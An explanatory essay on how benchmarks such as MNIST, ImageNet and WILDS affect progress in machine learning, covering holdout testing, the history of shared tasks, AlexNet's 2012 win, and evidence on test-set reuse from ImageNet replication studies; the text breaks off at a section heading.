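# How good benchmarks affect progress in machine learning: the cases of ImageNet and WILDS

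## What is a machine-learning benchmark, and how could one drive progress?

A machine-learning benchmark is a shared test, with a fixed task, fixed data and a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare their methods. Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs, called models, learn a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Researchers can rarely prove in advance that one learning method will beat another, so they test both on the same data. Most claims of progress in the field rest on such comparisons.

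ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs from 2009, is the benchmark people most often credit with speeding up research. In 2012 a neural network (a model built from layers of simple adjustable units) won ImageNet's yearly competition by a wide margin, and much of the field turned to deep learning, the use of networks with many layers. WILDS, a later collection, tests whether models still work when the data change, and most of the methods designed for this did not help on it. Both benchmarks are well made, but it is much less clear whether such benchmarks make research faster or mostly record research that was going fast anyway.

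### The four parts

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, divide a benchmark into four parts: a task, a dataset split into a training set and a test set, a metric, and a public leaderboard that ranks models by their scores. MNIST, a benchmark from 1998, has all four in simple form. The task is to identify the handwritten digit in a small grey image. The usual version has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, and the metric is either the share of test images a model gets right or the share it gets wrong. Yann LeCun, one of MNIST's creators, kept the leaderboard on his personal website.

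*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) reprints the MNIST leaderboard from February 1999. The simplest method misread 12% of the test digits, and the best neural network misread 0.7%. Current models misread about 0.13%, so MNIST is saturated, meaning the leading models all score so high that it no longer separates them.

### Training, testing and the holdout method

A model contains adjustable numbers, and training changes them until the model's answers fit the training set. The standard recipe, empirical risk minimization (ERM), looks for the settings with the lowest average error over all the training examples and ignores where each example came from. A model can score well on its own training data simply by memorizing it. Researchers therefore keep the test set out of training and measure the error there, a procedure that goes by the name of the holdout method. For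 a model f and a test set of n examples, the empirical error is

R̂(f) = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + ℓ(f(x₂), y₂) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Here x is an input, y is the correct answer (the label), f(x) is the model's answer, and ℓ is the penalty for that answer, in the simplest case 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong. Suppose five test images show the digits 3, 7, 7, 0 and 4, and a model labels them 3, 7, 1, 0 and 4. The penalties are 0, 0, 1, 0 and 0, so the empirical error is 1/5, or 20%.

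The empirical error on those five images matters only as an estimate of the expected error, which is the average penalty over an endless supply of new examples from the same source. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, the estimate is fair if the test data are independent of the model, are drawn independently from one fixed source, and are numerous enough. For a model with a true error of 5%, the estimate will typically be off by about 2.2 percentage points on a test set of 100 images and by about 0.2 points on one of 10,000. A hundred images are therefore too few to distinguish a model with 5% error from one with 6%, but MNIST's test set is large enough.

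Researchers routinely violate the independence condition by testing a model, adjusting it and testing it again on the same data. Hardt and Recht show how badly this could mislead them, using an example in which a large number of predictors guess at random on a yes-or-no task. If a researcher keeps the predictors that happen to beat 50% on the test set and combines them by vote, the combination scores well on that test set but does no better than chance on new data. With k models and n test examples, the gap between test error and true error can grow like √(k/n) when researchers choose models based on earlier scores, compared with √(log(k)/n) when they fix all the models beforehand. For 1,000 models and 10,000 test examples, ignoring constants, that is about 32 percentage points compared with fewer than 3. Real researchers do not behave like the voting scheme, and the damage in practice has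 been far smaller than the worst case allows.

The requirement of one fixed source matters most for WILDS. Statisticians call the source, with its particular mix of cases, a distribution. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. The raw data for MNIST had such a shift, because the training digits came from about two thousand US Census Bureau employees and the test digits from five hundred high-school students. MNIST's creators removed the shift by shuffling the two sets together and splitting them again, so an MNIST score measures in-distribution (ID) performance. If they had kept the original split, the score would have measured out-of-distribution (OOD) performance, which is usually worse.

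The employees and the students are each a domain, a group of data points from one source. A domain can also be a hospital, a camera or a country. Domain generalization means training on some domains to do well on others not seen in training, such as scans from a hospital that contributed no data. In a subpopulation shift, every group appears in the training data and only the proportions change. TIMIT, a speech dataset from 1988, has 70% male speakers, so a system trained on it would face such a shift at a call centre where half the callers are women. Researchers usually score models in this setting by their performance on the group where they do worst. A broader concern is external validity, the degree to which a result on one benchmark holds on other data and tasks.

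Many projects start with a model that has been pre-trained, or trained on a large general dataset, and then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, more specific one. For example, a model pre-trained on ImageNet can be fine-tuned to tell apart species that ImageNet does not cover. The source distribution is the one that supplied the original training data, and the target distribution is the one on which the model must perform. Fine-tuning data can come from either. Labelled examples from the target help a lot because they train the model on the conditions in which it will be used.

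### From punch cards to ImageNet

In 1959 Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky of Bell Labs built a scanner to test programs that read handwriting. Several American laboratories had proposed such programs, but each had tested only its own programs. Highleyman and Kamentsky collected the capital letters and the ten digits from 50 writers, 1,800 characters in all, and stored them on punch cards as grids of 12 by 12 dots. Woody Bledsoe and a colleague had reported that their method recognized 78.4% of hand-printed characters, but it recognized 19.6% of those on the Bell Labs cards (Orr and Kang, *AI as a Sport*, 2024).

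Bledsoe found the figure suspiciously low and asked for the data, and Highleyman mailed him the cards. Bledsoe then trained on 40 of the writers and tested on the other ten, which may be the first train-test split, and still got an error rate of about 60%. Chao Kong Chow, at the Burroughs Corporation, reduced the error to 41.7% with the same split. A team at the Stanford Research Institute later reached 31.7%, on characters that human readers misread 15.7% of the time. Bledsoe and the Stanford team both concluded that they needed far more data. There is little record of the data after that. Highleyman had left the field by 1963, and Hardt and Recht estimate that fewer than twenty copies of the cards may ever have existed.

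Benchmarks came back in the 1980s because the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, had stopped trusting researchers. It had spent freely on artificial intelligence in the 1960s and got little of what the field had promised. When DARPA returned to speech and language research in the mid-1980s, its program manager Charles Wayne insisted on measurement. *Language resources, intelligence, and community* (Liberman, 2018) describes the resulting arrangement, which the linguist Mark Liberman later named the common task framework. A project began with a published task definition, scoring software and training data. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, as a neutral party, held back the final test data for periodic public evaluations. When the results came out, participants had to explain their methods to the sponsor and to one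 another.

Researchers complained that being tested twice a year was like being back in first grade. Yet some of them were soon testing themselves every hour, and groups joined without any DARPA money. The habit spread through language research, where few papers had an evaluation section in the early 1990s but most did a decade later, as Church and Hestness (2019) recall in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*. Machine learning more widely got shared datasets from 1987, when David Aha, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, put a collection of small ones online. MNIST followed in 1998, and then ImageNet, on a larger scale. The ImageNet competition, which ran from 2010 to 2017, required models to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, including 118 dog breeds.

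### Four ways a benchmark could speed research

A benchmark could make research faster by focusing researchers' attention, ruling out ideas that do not work, supplying training data, or making results easy to compare. It could do any one of these without the others, and the evidence for each is different.

Attention is the easiest to see. In 2006 the film-rental company Netflix offered a million dollars to whoever could predict its customers' ratings 10% more accurately than its own system. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in *Datasets*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness, report 5,169 teams, 44,014 submissions and years of academic interest afterwards. To show that the benchmark drove progress, one would also want evidence that researchers moved to the problem faster than to similar problems without a benchmark, and that something useful came of it. Netflix never used the winning system,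 which combined 104 algorithms, because it judged that the extra accuracy didn't justify the engineering work. Attention to one problem also leaves less for others. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, drew on interviews and publication data to argue that AI's most dramatic progress came largely because benchmarking narrowed the field to measurable tasks. They also found that deep learning grew at the expense of other lines of research, some of which might have done better on explainability or energy use.

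We can see weeding out when a method's reputation changes after a test on shared data. The reputation of Bledsoe's method clearly fell after such a test. A test can also raise a method's reputation, as happened with matrix factorization, which describes each customer and each film by a short list of numbers and predicts a rating from how well the two lists match. Researchers had proposed it for film recommendations in 1998, but it only became clear on the Netflix leaderboard that it beat the usual practice of looking up similar customers or films.

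But a benchmark can also lead researchers to abandon the wrong method. On MNIST in 1999, the best support vector machine, a rival technique with far simpler mathematics, had an error rate of 0.8%, compared with 0.7% for the best neural network. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan name the close contest on handwritten digits as one reason interest in neural networks dwindled in the 1990s, well before ImageNet showed a clear gap. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that the field should judge work by its ideas, also claims that which method wins often depends more on the choice of test set than on the method. The methods that researchers drop because of a benchmark should therefore do worse on other data too.

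Training data would help even if nobody compared scores. A researcher can show this effect by training the same model with and without the dataset, or by pre-training on it and checking whether results on another task improve. This makes it the easiest of the four effects to prove by experiment. It also has the least to do with benchmarks, since a large set of labelled photographs with no leaderboard would help in the same way. Highleyman's cards, by contrast, could expose a bad method, but there were too few of them to train a good one.

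Without a shared benchmark, each laboratory would collect its own test data and publish its procedure, as laboratories in most sciences do. But when a team rebuilt ImageNet's test set by the original procedure, accuracy dropped by about as much as five years of progress had added. Two laboratories with separate photographs could not have told whether one had a better method or just easier pictures. If easy comparison matters, then after a benchmark appears researchers should test more often and build on gains too small to notice before, and more newcomers should take part. Liberman reports roughly this from thirty years of common tasks, with progress coming mostly from many small improvements and error rates falling by a fixed percentage a year until they levelled off. (At 10% a year, a 30% error rate would fall to about 10% after a decade.) An abstract from the American Association for the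 Advancement of Science (AAAS, 2011) likewise suggests that the most important effects of DARPA's common tasks may have been lower barriers to entry and faster scientific communication. These accounts come from people close to the programs, and Liberman's own institution distributes such datasets, so they should be discounted somewhat, though the hourly testing is at least a concrete change in behavior.

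### The missing comparison

Even strong evidence on all four counts would not settle whether a benchmark drove progress, because nobody can observe the same field without it. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), a collection of researchers' opinions, Andrew Gordon Wilson says that without benchmarks like ImageNet the community might have needed many more years to embrace deep learning, and might still not have done so. This is plausible, since deep learning carried a stigma and it took a striking result on a test that everyone understood to change minds, but it is still a guess about what would have happened without those benchmarks.

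Comparing a field before and after it adopted benchmarks is a natural but weak substitute. AI research advanced faster after 1987 than before, but computers also became faster and data more plentiful over the same decades. Koch and Peterson themselves attribute deep learning's takeover to large datasets and computing power rather than to any major intellectual advance. A better approach would compare fields that adopted shared tasks early with fields that adopted them late. Information retrieval, the study of search, has had them since the 1960s. Even with this approach, the early adopters may have had problems that were easier to score.

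A fair estimate of what benchmarks do for research has to count the forgotten ones along with MNIST and ImageNet. Moritz Hardt, in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, accepts that benchmarks have worked but calls this more a hindsight observation than a scientific lesson. Some benchmarks may even owe part of their fame to the progress made on them. Orr and Kang describe how a team picks a dataset, perhaps only because it is at hand, and its model succeeds, so later teams must use the same dataset to claim an improvement. Highleyman's cards had a clear task and a train-test split, and the error on them fell by almost half from Bledsoe's attempt to the Stanford team's. Yet hardly anyone remembered them by the time benchmarks became common in the late 1980s.

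## What did ImageNet contribute to the rise of deep learning?

ImageNet gave computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images, the large stock of labelled examples that Bledsoe had wanted for handwriting half a century earlier. From 2010 it also gave the field a yearly contest. The images and the contest contributed to the rise of deep learning in different ways, though people who credit ImageNet often mean both. The breakthrough of 2012 probably could not have happened without the images. The contest mattered mostly afterwards, because it made other researchers believe the result and act on it quickly.

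### Building the dataset

Fei-Fei Li started ImageNet in 2007 as a new assistant professor at Princeton. During her doctorate she had built Caltech 101, a set of 9,000 images in 101 categories, and noticed that recognition programs did better with more images and greater variety. According to journalist Timothy B. Lee's history *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* (Understanding AI, 2024), she then came across an estimate that a person recognizes about 30,000 kinds of object, and set out to collect pictures of everything people commonly see. A mentor told her she had taken the idea "way too far".

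ImageNet took its list of objects from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. WordNet calls each meaning a synset, short for synonym set, and arranges the synsets in a hierarchy, so that a husky is a working dog, a working dog is a dog, and so on up to mammal. A river bank and a savings bank are separate synsets, which helped Li's team avoid confusing different meanings of the same word. WordNet has about 80,000 synsets for nouns, and the team hoped to find 500 to 1,000 good pictures for most of them.

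To find images for each synset, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009, *ImageNet*) sent its synonyms to several image search engines. The engines returned at most about a thousand pictures per query, so the team added variations. Besides "whippet", they searched for "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound", and then for the same words in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Only about one search result in ten showed the right thing, so the team gathered an average of more than 10,000 candidates per synset and needed people to remove most of them.

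Li first thought of hiring Princeton undergraduates to label the images, but she and her student Jia Deng worked out that this would take more than 18 years. Using Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay, cut the time to about two years. About 49,000 workers in 167 countries took part. Each saw a definition with a batch of candidate pictures and marked the ones that matched it.

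Workers made mistakes, and on some categories they disagreed a lot, so the team varied the number of votes by category. At least ten workers first voted on a sample of pictures from each category, and the team used those votes to calculate how reliable any given tally was. Two votes in favor and none against meant a 97% chance that a picture showed a cat, but only an 83% chance that it showed a Burmese cat, so the team sent pictures of Burmese cats to more workers. In a check by separate reviewers, 99.7% of the accepted pictures were right, though later audits found more problems with the labels. In *On the Genealogy of Machine Learning Datasets*, a critical history, Denton, Hanna and colleagues (2021) object that texts about ImageNet make this labor nearly invisible and treat accumulating data as a good in itself.

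The 2009 ImageNet paper presented 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories, and by 2014 the collection had grown to 14.2 million in 21,841. Deng and colleagues offered it as both a benchmark and a training resource. They had some early evidence that more images would help. A simple method that compares a new image with stored ones recognized animals better when it could search all of ImageNet's images than when it had only 100 per category.

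Few people noticed the ImageNet paper. The conference that accepted it gave it a poster instead of a talk. The team handed out ImageNet pens to attract visitors, according to the journalist Dave Gershgorn, quoted in Deep Dojo's *The Story Behind ImageNet*. Many researchers doubted that existing algorithms could make use of so many pictures.

### The yearly contest

Li turned ImageNet into a competition partly to get people interested. It began in 2010 alongside PASCAL VOC, an older and much smaller image contest. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) is the organizers' account of the competition. They picked 1,000 categories, none of which contained another, and supplied about 1.2 million training images, 50,000 images for checking progress and 100,000 to 150,000 for the final test. Entrants received the test images without labels and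 uploaded their answers to a server. The organizers announced the results at the end and invited the best teams to explain their methods at a workshop, much as DARPA had done with speech.

The scoring rule had to deal with an awkward fact about the labels. With more than a million images, the organizers could afford to label only one object in each, and many photographs show several. If a picture contains a strawberry and an apple and its label is "strawberry", a program that answers "apple" has done nothing wrong. The organizers therefore let a program give five answers for each image and counted it right if any of them matched the label. For N test images,

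top-5 error = (1/N) × (m₁ + m₂ + … + m_N)

where m is 0 for an image if one of the five answers matches and 1 if none does. Pure guessing gives an error of 99.5%. In the first two years the organizers also calculated the error on the first answer alone, and a graded error under which taking one breed of dog for another costs less than taking a dog for a container ship. All three measures put the entries in the same order, so from 2012 they kept only the top-5 error.

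| Year | Winner | Method | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC Labs and partners | Hand-designed features, support vector machine | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe | Hand-designed features, support vector machine | 25.8% |
| 2012 | University of Toronto (AlexNet) | Convolutional networks, 8 layers | 16.4% (15.3% with extra training data) |
| 2013 | Clarifai | Several convolutional networks, averaged | 11.7% (11.2% with extra training data) |
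| 2014 | Google (GoogLeNet) | Convolutional networks, 22 layers | 6.7% |
| 2015 | Microsoft Research (ResNet) | Residual networks, up to 152 layers | 3.57% |

For comparison, Russakovsky and colleagues had a person practise on 500 of the images and then label 1,500 from the test set. That person's top-5 error was 5.1%. A second person, who had practised on only 100, had an error of 12.0% and often made mistakes because they did not think of the right category among the thousand.

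The 2010 and 2011 winners used the same approach as most of the field at the time. Programmers wrote rules for turning a photograph into a list of features, such as the directions of edges in each small patch, and a support vector machine learned to classify the lists. Li found the results disappointing. The number of teams fell from 11 to 4 in the second year, and she writes in her memoir that she began to wonder whether ImageNet was a lost bet.

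The hand-designed methods had more or less stopped improving. In 2012 the best of them had an error of 26.2%, slightly worse than the 25.8% achieved by the previous year's winner, the Xerox team, whose own error rose to 27.1%. The organizers had replaced 90 categories with dog breeds, which may explain some of the increase, but AlexNet's gain was not part of a steady improvement.

### What AlexNet consisted of

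Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, graduate students at the University of Toronto, built the convolutional network AlexNet with their adviser Geoffrey Hinton. Its first layer has 96 filters, each a grid of adjustable weights covering 11 by 11 pixels. The network slides every filter across the photograph and records how well each spot matches it, so a filter for vertical edges can detect them anywhere in the image. Four more convolutional layers each take the previous layer's output and detect larger patterns. Three final layers, which connect every unit to every unit in the layer below, turn these patterns into a probability for each of the 1,000 categories. Training on raw pixel colors set all 60 million of the network's adjustable numbers, including the filter weights, which nobody designed by hand.

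The network in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) has 60 million parameters, which is a lot to set even with ImageNet. The paper points out that choosing one category out of 1,000 supplies about 10 bits of information. The 1.2 million training images therefore supply about 12 million bits, and a network with far more parameters than that tends to memorize its examples.

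They had two main remedies for overfitting. One was to train on shifted and mirrored crops of each photograph, which gave 2,048 versions of every image. The other was dropout, which Hinton's group had just invented. Each time the network sees a training image, dropout switches off a random half of the units in two of its layers. A unit then cannot rely on particular other units, so it has to learn features that are useful in combination with many different ones. Leaving out either remedy made the network overfit badly.

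The other obstacle was training speed. Most earlier networks passed each unit's result through an S-shaped curve, and learning is very slow where the curve flattens at either end. AlexNet's units use f(x) = max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In a smaller test network, this change made training about six times as fast. The Toronto team also wrote software to run the network on two graphics processors (GPUs), chips that Nvidia sold for video games. Training took five to six days.

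A single AlexNet had a top-5 error of 18.2%, and averaging the predictions of five similar networks reduced it to 16.4%. The team's best entry added two networks that were pre-trained on all of ImageNet, about 15 million images, and fine-tuned on the contest's training images, which represented the target distribution. Its error was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. About one point of this 11-point margin came from the additional data; with equal data, the margin was just under 10 points. The difference was too large to be due to chance, since on a test set of this size the 99.9% confidence interval for the 16.4% entry is 16.0% to 16.8%.

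Most of the 10-point lead seems to have come from training a large, deep network on a million photographs, which the faster units and dropout made feasible. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton measured several of their refinements separately, and these add up to less than 3 points. A scheme that makes neighboring units compete lowered the top-5 error by 1.2 points, using a second GPU to train a larger network lowered it by another 1.2, and a change in how the network summarizes neighboring units lowered it by 0.3.

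### Methods that spread

After 2012 the contest grew, and the great majority of teams used convolutional networks. Russakovsky and colleagues count 24 teams in 2013, more than in the three previous years combined, and 36 in 2014. Oxford's Visual Geometry Group, which had come third in 2012 with hand-designed features and an error of 27.0%, came second in 2014 with networks of up to 19 layers and an error of 7.3%. Companies took up neural networks too, and within months of the 2012 contest Google had paid $44 million for a firm consisting of Hinton and his two students.

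Batch normalization, which Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy of Google introduced in early 2015, owes much of its early reputation to ImageNet scores. It rescales the values that enter a layer so that their average and spread stay steady from one small batch of training images to the next. On ImageNet, it let a leading network reach the same accuracy in one-fourteenth of the training steps, and researchers soon put it in most image networks.

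Later that year, Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft found a way to train much deeper networks. Beyond a certain number of layers, adding more had made a network worse even on its training images, so overfitting could not be the reason. Their residual network gives each block of layers a shortcut that adds the block's input to its output, so a block that would have turned x into F(x) produces x + F(x) instead. A block that isn't needed can learn to make F(x) zero and pass x along unchanged, so extra layers do much less harm. Residual networks made 152 layers practical and won the 2015 contest. The same shortcuts are now a standard part of the networks behind language models.

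Dropout is a less clear case, since Hinton's group had already reported gains from it on handwriting and speech. It also became less important in image networks once researchers adopted batch normalization. Researchers almost entirely stopped using another part of AlexNet, the competition between neighboring units, after the Oxford group found in 2014 that it did not improve their deeper networks. One would hope that a benchmark helps researchers discard ineffective techniques in this way, and here it took only two years.

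### Older networks, faster chips and earlier successes

AlexNet's basic design predated ImageNet. Yann LeCun had trained convolutional networks to read handwritten digits around 1990, and by the mid-1990s banks were using his system to process checks. According to Understanding AI, a network that LeCun described in 1998 had seven layers and 60,000 adjustable numbers. AlexNet, in 2012, had eight layers and a thousand times as many adjustable numbers, but was otherwise quite similar.

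Training at this scale required GPUs as much as images, and without GPUs there would have been no AlexNet in 2012, even with ImageNet. According to Understanding AI, GPUs were hundreds of times faster than an ordinary processor. Even if they were only a hundred times faster, AlexNet's five or six days of training would have taken a year and a half on an ordinary processor. University of Toronto's *Neural net behind Geoffrey Hinton's Nobel Prize to be preserved* describes how Krizhevsky spent about a year adjusting and retraining the network until it beat the competition. Nvidia had opened its chips to general computing in 2006 without neural networks in mind.

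Deep learning was also gaining ground in speech recognition before the ImageNet contest made it famous. In 2009 Hinton's group used Nvidia's chips to train a network for speech recognition, and the results surprised even Hinton. By 2012 speech researchers at Microsoft, Google and IBM had also reported gains from deep networks. This progress did not depend on ImageNet, but it did depend on benchmarks, because Hinton's group had shown its early gains on TIMIT, a speech dataset from 1988.

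Convolutional networks trained on GPUs were already winning image contests a year before AlexNet. In 2011, Dan Cireşan, Jürgen Schmidhuber and colleagues in Switzerland used them to win a contest for recognizing German traffic signs, with fewer errors than humans made. Their error on MNIST was below 0.3%.

Most vision researchers were unmoved by these successes because they regarded MNIST and similar sets of tiny pictures as toys, and good results on toys had misled the field before. In a 2017 prologue to their paper, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton recall that a leading vision conference had rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators on the grounds that a neural network could not teach anyone how to design a vision system. The successes make it hard to believe that deep learning would have stayed on the margins without ImageNet. They also show that winning a contest was not enough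 to persuade the field unless researchers respected the contest.

### The images or the contest?

PASCAL VOC was the closest equivalent to an ImageNet contest without ImageNet's data. It ran every year from 2005, with standard scoring and a workshop, and leading vision groups took it seriously. But it had only 20 categories, and its 2012 edition had 5,717 fully annotated training images. Even at a generous 20 bits per image, a yes or no for every category, those images would supply about 114,000 bits to train a network with 60 million parameters. ImageNet's training set offered a hundred times as much. Seven years of competition on PASCAL did not bring deep learning into mainstream computer vision, and it is hard to see how more competition on so few images could have done so.

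Soon after AlexNet, Ross Girshick and colleagues at Berkeley took a network pre-trained on ImageNet, fine-tuned it on PASCAL's own images (the target distribution), and beat the previous best methods on PASCAL by a wide margin. Researchers working on PASCAL had lacked a way to train a large network. Pre-training on ImageNet gave them one, and it required only ImageNet's images, not its leaderboard. This result is the strongest evidence that the images mattered as training data.

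At least one later gain came mostly from better methods rather than more data. In object detection, where a program must also draw a box around each object, the winning score rose from 22.6 to 43.9 out of 100 between the 2013 and 2014 contests. The organizers had enlarged the training set in between, and teams could now add outside images. Russakovsky and colleagues compared the same methods with and without the new data and found that each addition raised scores by 1 to 4 points. A team from Amsterdam gained nearly 6 points that year from a better method on the same data. However, the enlarged set had only about 15% more images, so the comparison is little evidence of how much it helped to go from PASCAL's thousands of images to ImageNet's million.

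Another result partly tests whether the images would have been enough without the contest. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton also ran their network on a larger version of ImageNet, with 10,184 categories, that was not part of the competition. The network's top-5 error was 40.9%, compared with 60.9% for the best published result. That 20-point lead is about twice its lead in the contest. If no contest had existed, the Toronto team could have published this result and made a good case for deep learning.

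A result on the larger dataset alone would have been easier to dismiss, because that dataset had no agreed test set, and Toronto and the group with the previous best result had divided the images differently. In the contest, five other teams had tuned their preferred methods for the same images and the same deadline, and the organizers withheld the test labels. One leading skeptic had told Hinton beforehand that only results on the real-world datasets vision researchers already used would be convincing. When Krizhevsky presented the winning entry in Florence in October 2012, LeCun stood up and called it proof. Others in the room still wondered whether the result was fragile, or would hold only for labelling whole images. They tried the method themselves, and most of the doubts had gone within a year or two.

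I think the contest helped mainly after the discovery, by shortening the argument over it. It may also have helped earlier, by giving Krizhevsky an error rate to beat during the year he spent adjusting his network. But he could have aimed at published error rates on the same images instead, and the team did most of its experiments on the 2010 test set, whose labels were public.

### What participants and historians say

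The Toronto team gives most of the credit to the data. In the epilogue to the 2017 reprint, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton praise the pioneers of convolutional networks but call Li's dataset the "essential missing ingredient". On this account, neural networks would have continued to look worse than they were without ImageNet. In the original 2012 paper, however, they write that all their experiments suggest the results would improve with faster GPUs and bigger datasets. Both were on the way in any case, so the lack of ImageNet may only have delayed progress.

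Li divides the credit more evenly. In a 2024 interview at the Computer History Museum, quoted by Understanding AI, she said that "three fundamental elements of modern AI converged for the first time" in AlexNet: neural networks, big data and GPU computing. On this account, the 2012 result depended on all three. She counts ImageNet as data there and doesn't mention the competition. In *Searching for Computer Vision North Stars*, Li and Krishna (2022) give more weight to common goals, arguing that much of the progress in object recognition came from researchers pursuing a few critical problems together. This suggests that the field would have made less progress if it had had the data but scattered its efforts. But object recognition was already the shared goal of Caltech 101 and PASCAL, so the goal alone cannot explain the timing of the breakthrough.

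Hinton joked, according to the University of Toronto, that Sutskever wanted to try a deep network on ImageNet, Krizhevsky got it working, and Hinton himself "got the Nobel Prize". The timing supports his emphasis on people, since ImageNet had been public for three years and its contest had run twice before anyone entered a deep network. Without Sutskever's hunch and Krizhevsky's programming, the same images and chips might not have led to a breakthrough in 2012.

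Historians and journalists tend to treat AlexNet as the starting point of deep learning's rise. Hsu (2025), in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, writes for the Computer History Museum that the network "kick-started" today's prevailing approach to AI. Gershgorn traces the boom to a single event, the announcement of the 2012 contest results. This overstates the contest's role, since speech recognition was already switching to deep learning. Moritz Hardt, in his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls ImageNet "inseparable" from the deep learning revolution. That is true of the history, but it doesn't imply any view of what would have happened without ImageNet.

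### How long the delay might have been

Other datasets allow a rough guess at whether deep learning needed ImageNet in particular. TinyImages, a collection of 80 million pictures, appeared before ImageNet, but its pictures were only 32 pixels wide and most of the labels were wrong. The next serious candidate was COCO, which Microsoft and university researchers released in 2014, with 328,000 images and 2.5 million outlined objects. In 2018, Kaiming He and colleagues showed that object detectors trained from scratch on COCO could match detectors pre-trained on ImageNet if trained for long enough, so a dataset of COCO's size can support deep networks. Hardt also describes ImageNot, a deliberately messy dataset that resembles ImageNet only in size. The main networks of the period rank in the same order on it as on ImageNet, which suggests that ImageNet's careful labeling may not have been essential.

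Judging by these dates, computer vision might have turned to deep learning two or three years later without ImageNet. That estimate could easily be too low, because COCO's creators had ImageNet's example to follow, and the detectors of 2018 relied on residual networks and normalization, which researchers had developed on ImageNet.

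## Did progress on ImageNet carry over to other images and tasks?

Networks that did better on ImageNet usually did better on other photographs too, though they did not keep the same scores. One of Microsoft's residual networks labels 78% of ImageNet's test images correctly, but only 67% of new photographs that a later team collected in nearly the same way. ImageNet scores have been a much poorer guide to which model is better on images that look little like web photographs, such as X-rays or pictures from wildlife cameras.

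### Why reuse should have spoiled the test set

The contest's organizers kept the labels of the final test images secret but published the labels of the 50,000 images meant for checking progress. Most researchers used those 50,000 images both to develop their networks and to report their results, so in practice the images became ImageNet's test set. The usual score is top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which a model's first answer matches the label.

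A score on 50,000 images is very precise if nobody has used the images to build the model. For a model with a true accuracy of 75%, the standard error is

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 50,000) ≈ 0.0019

or about 0.2 percentage points. Testing many models gives luck more chances, but this matters less than one might expect. Suppose researchers fix k = 1,000 models before they see any scores. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, there is at least a 95% chance that every one of the 1,000 scores lies within

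√(ln(2k / 0.05) / (2 × 50,000)) ≈ 0.010

of the model's true accuracy, which is about one point. Even a million models would raise the margin to just 1.3 points.

But researchers do look at the scores, and then they change their models. For 1,000 models chosen in this way, the worst-case error on n = 50,000 images is of the order of

√(k/n) = √(1,000 / 50,000) ≈ 0.14

or 14 points. That would be enough to make years of progress an illusion.

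### A second test set

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, looked for this damage by building a new test set that no model could have adapted to. They took photographs from Flickr, as ImageNet's creators had, that were uploaded in the same period. Mechanical Turk workers then followed the original instructions to mark which pictures in a grid of 48 matched a category. The team mixed some of the old test images into the grids to see how often workers selected them. For each category, it then drew ten new pictures that workers had selected about as often as ImageNet's own, and removed any wrong ones by hand.

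Every model did worse on the 10,000 new images, by 11 to 14 points in most cases.

| Network | Accuracy on the original test set | Accuracy on the new test set |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |
| VGG-19 (the Oxford group's design) | 74.2% | 61.9% |
| ResNet-152 (Microsoft's residual network) | 78.3% | 67.0% |
| PNASNet (the highest scorer on the original set) | 82.9% | 72.2% |

The order of the models hardly changed, and a straight line fits the results well:

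new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points

The slope of 1.11 is the main evidence against the idea that reusing the old images inflated scores. Later networks followed more rounds of adjustment on those images, so if reuse had inflated scores, they should have lost the most accuracy on the new images. They lost slightly less than earlier networks. For example, PNASNet led VGG-19 by 8.7 points on the old images and by 10.3 points on the new ones.

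Luck in drawing the 10,000 images could explain only about one point of the drop. Recht and colleagues attributed most of it to the new pictures being slightly harder. To show how easily this can happen, they made two more test sets from the same pool of photographs, again with correct labels. When they required at least 70% of workers to have selected each picture, average accuracy was 3.2 points lower than on the original test set. When they used the ten most frequently selected pictures in each category, it was 2.1 points higher than on the original. Across the three new test sets, average accuracy varied by 14 points depending on which correctly labelled pictures were chosen, about as much as separated the worst and best convolutional networks after AlexNet.

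Much of the extra difficulty seems to have been an unintended result of how the new pictures were selected. With only about ten votes per picture, an unclear picture sometimes got a high tally by luck, so the new pictures were less clear on average than ImageNet pictures with the same tallies. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, measured the tallies again and corrected for this bias. The correction left 3.6 points (give or take 1.5) of the average 11.7-point drop in accuracy unexplained.

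People label the two sets almost equally well. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Vaishaal Shankar and colleagues, 2020) compared people with models on both, and accepted any correct label when a picture had several. The models still lost 5 to 8 percentage points of accuracy on the new images, while two of the human labelers lost less than one. So the networks' dependence on easy pictures is a real weakness, even if reuse of the test set did not cause it.

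Recht and colleagues could not rule out that reusing the test set had inflated every model's score by the same amount, since this would leave both the order and the slope unchanged. Results from other competitions make a large effect less likely. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019) covers more than a hundred contests on the website Kaggle, where entrants check their progress on one test set and the organizers decide the final ranking with a second set that they use only once. Comparing the two rankings gave little evidence of substantial overfitting.

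### Why reuse did so little harm

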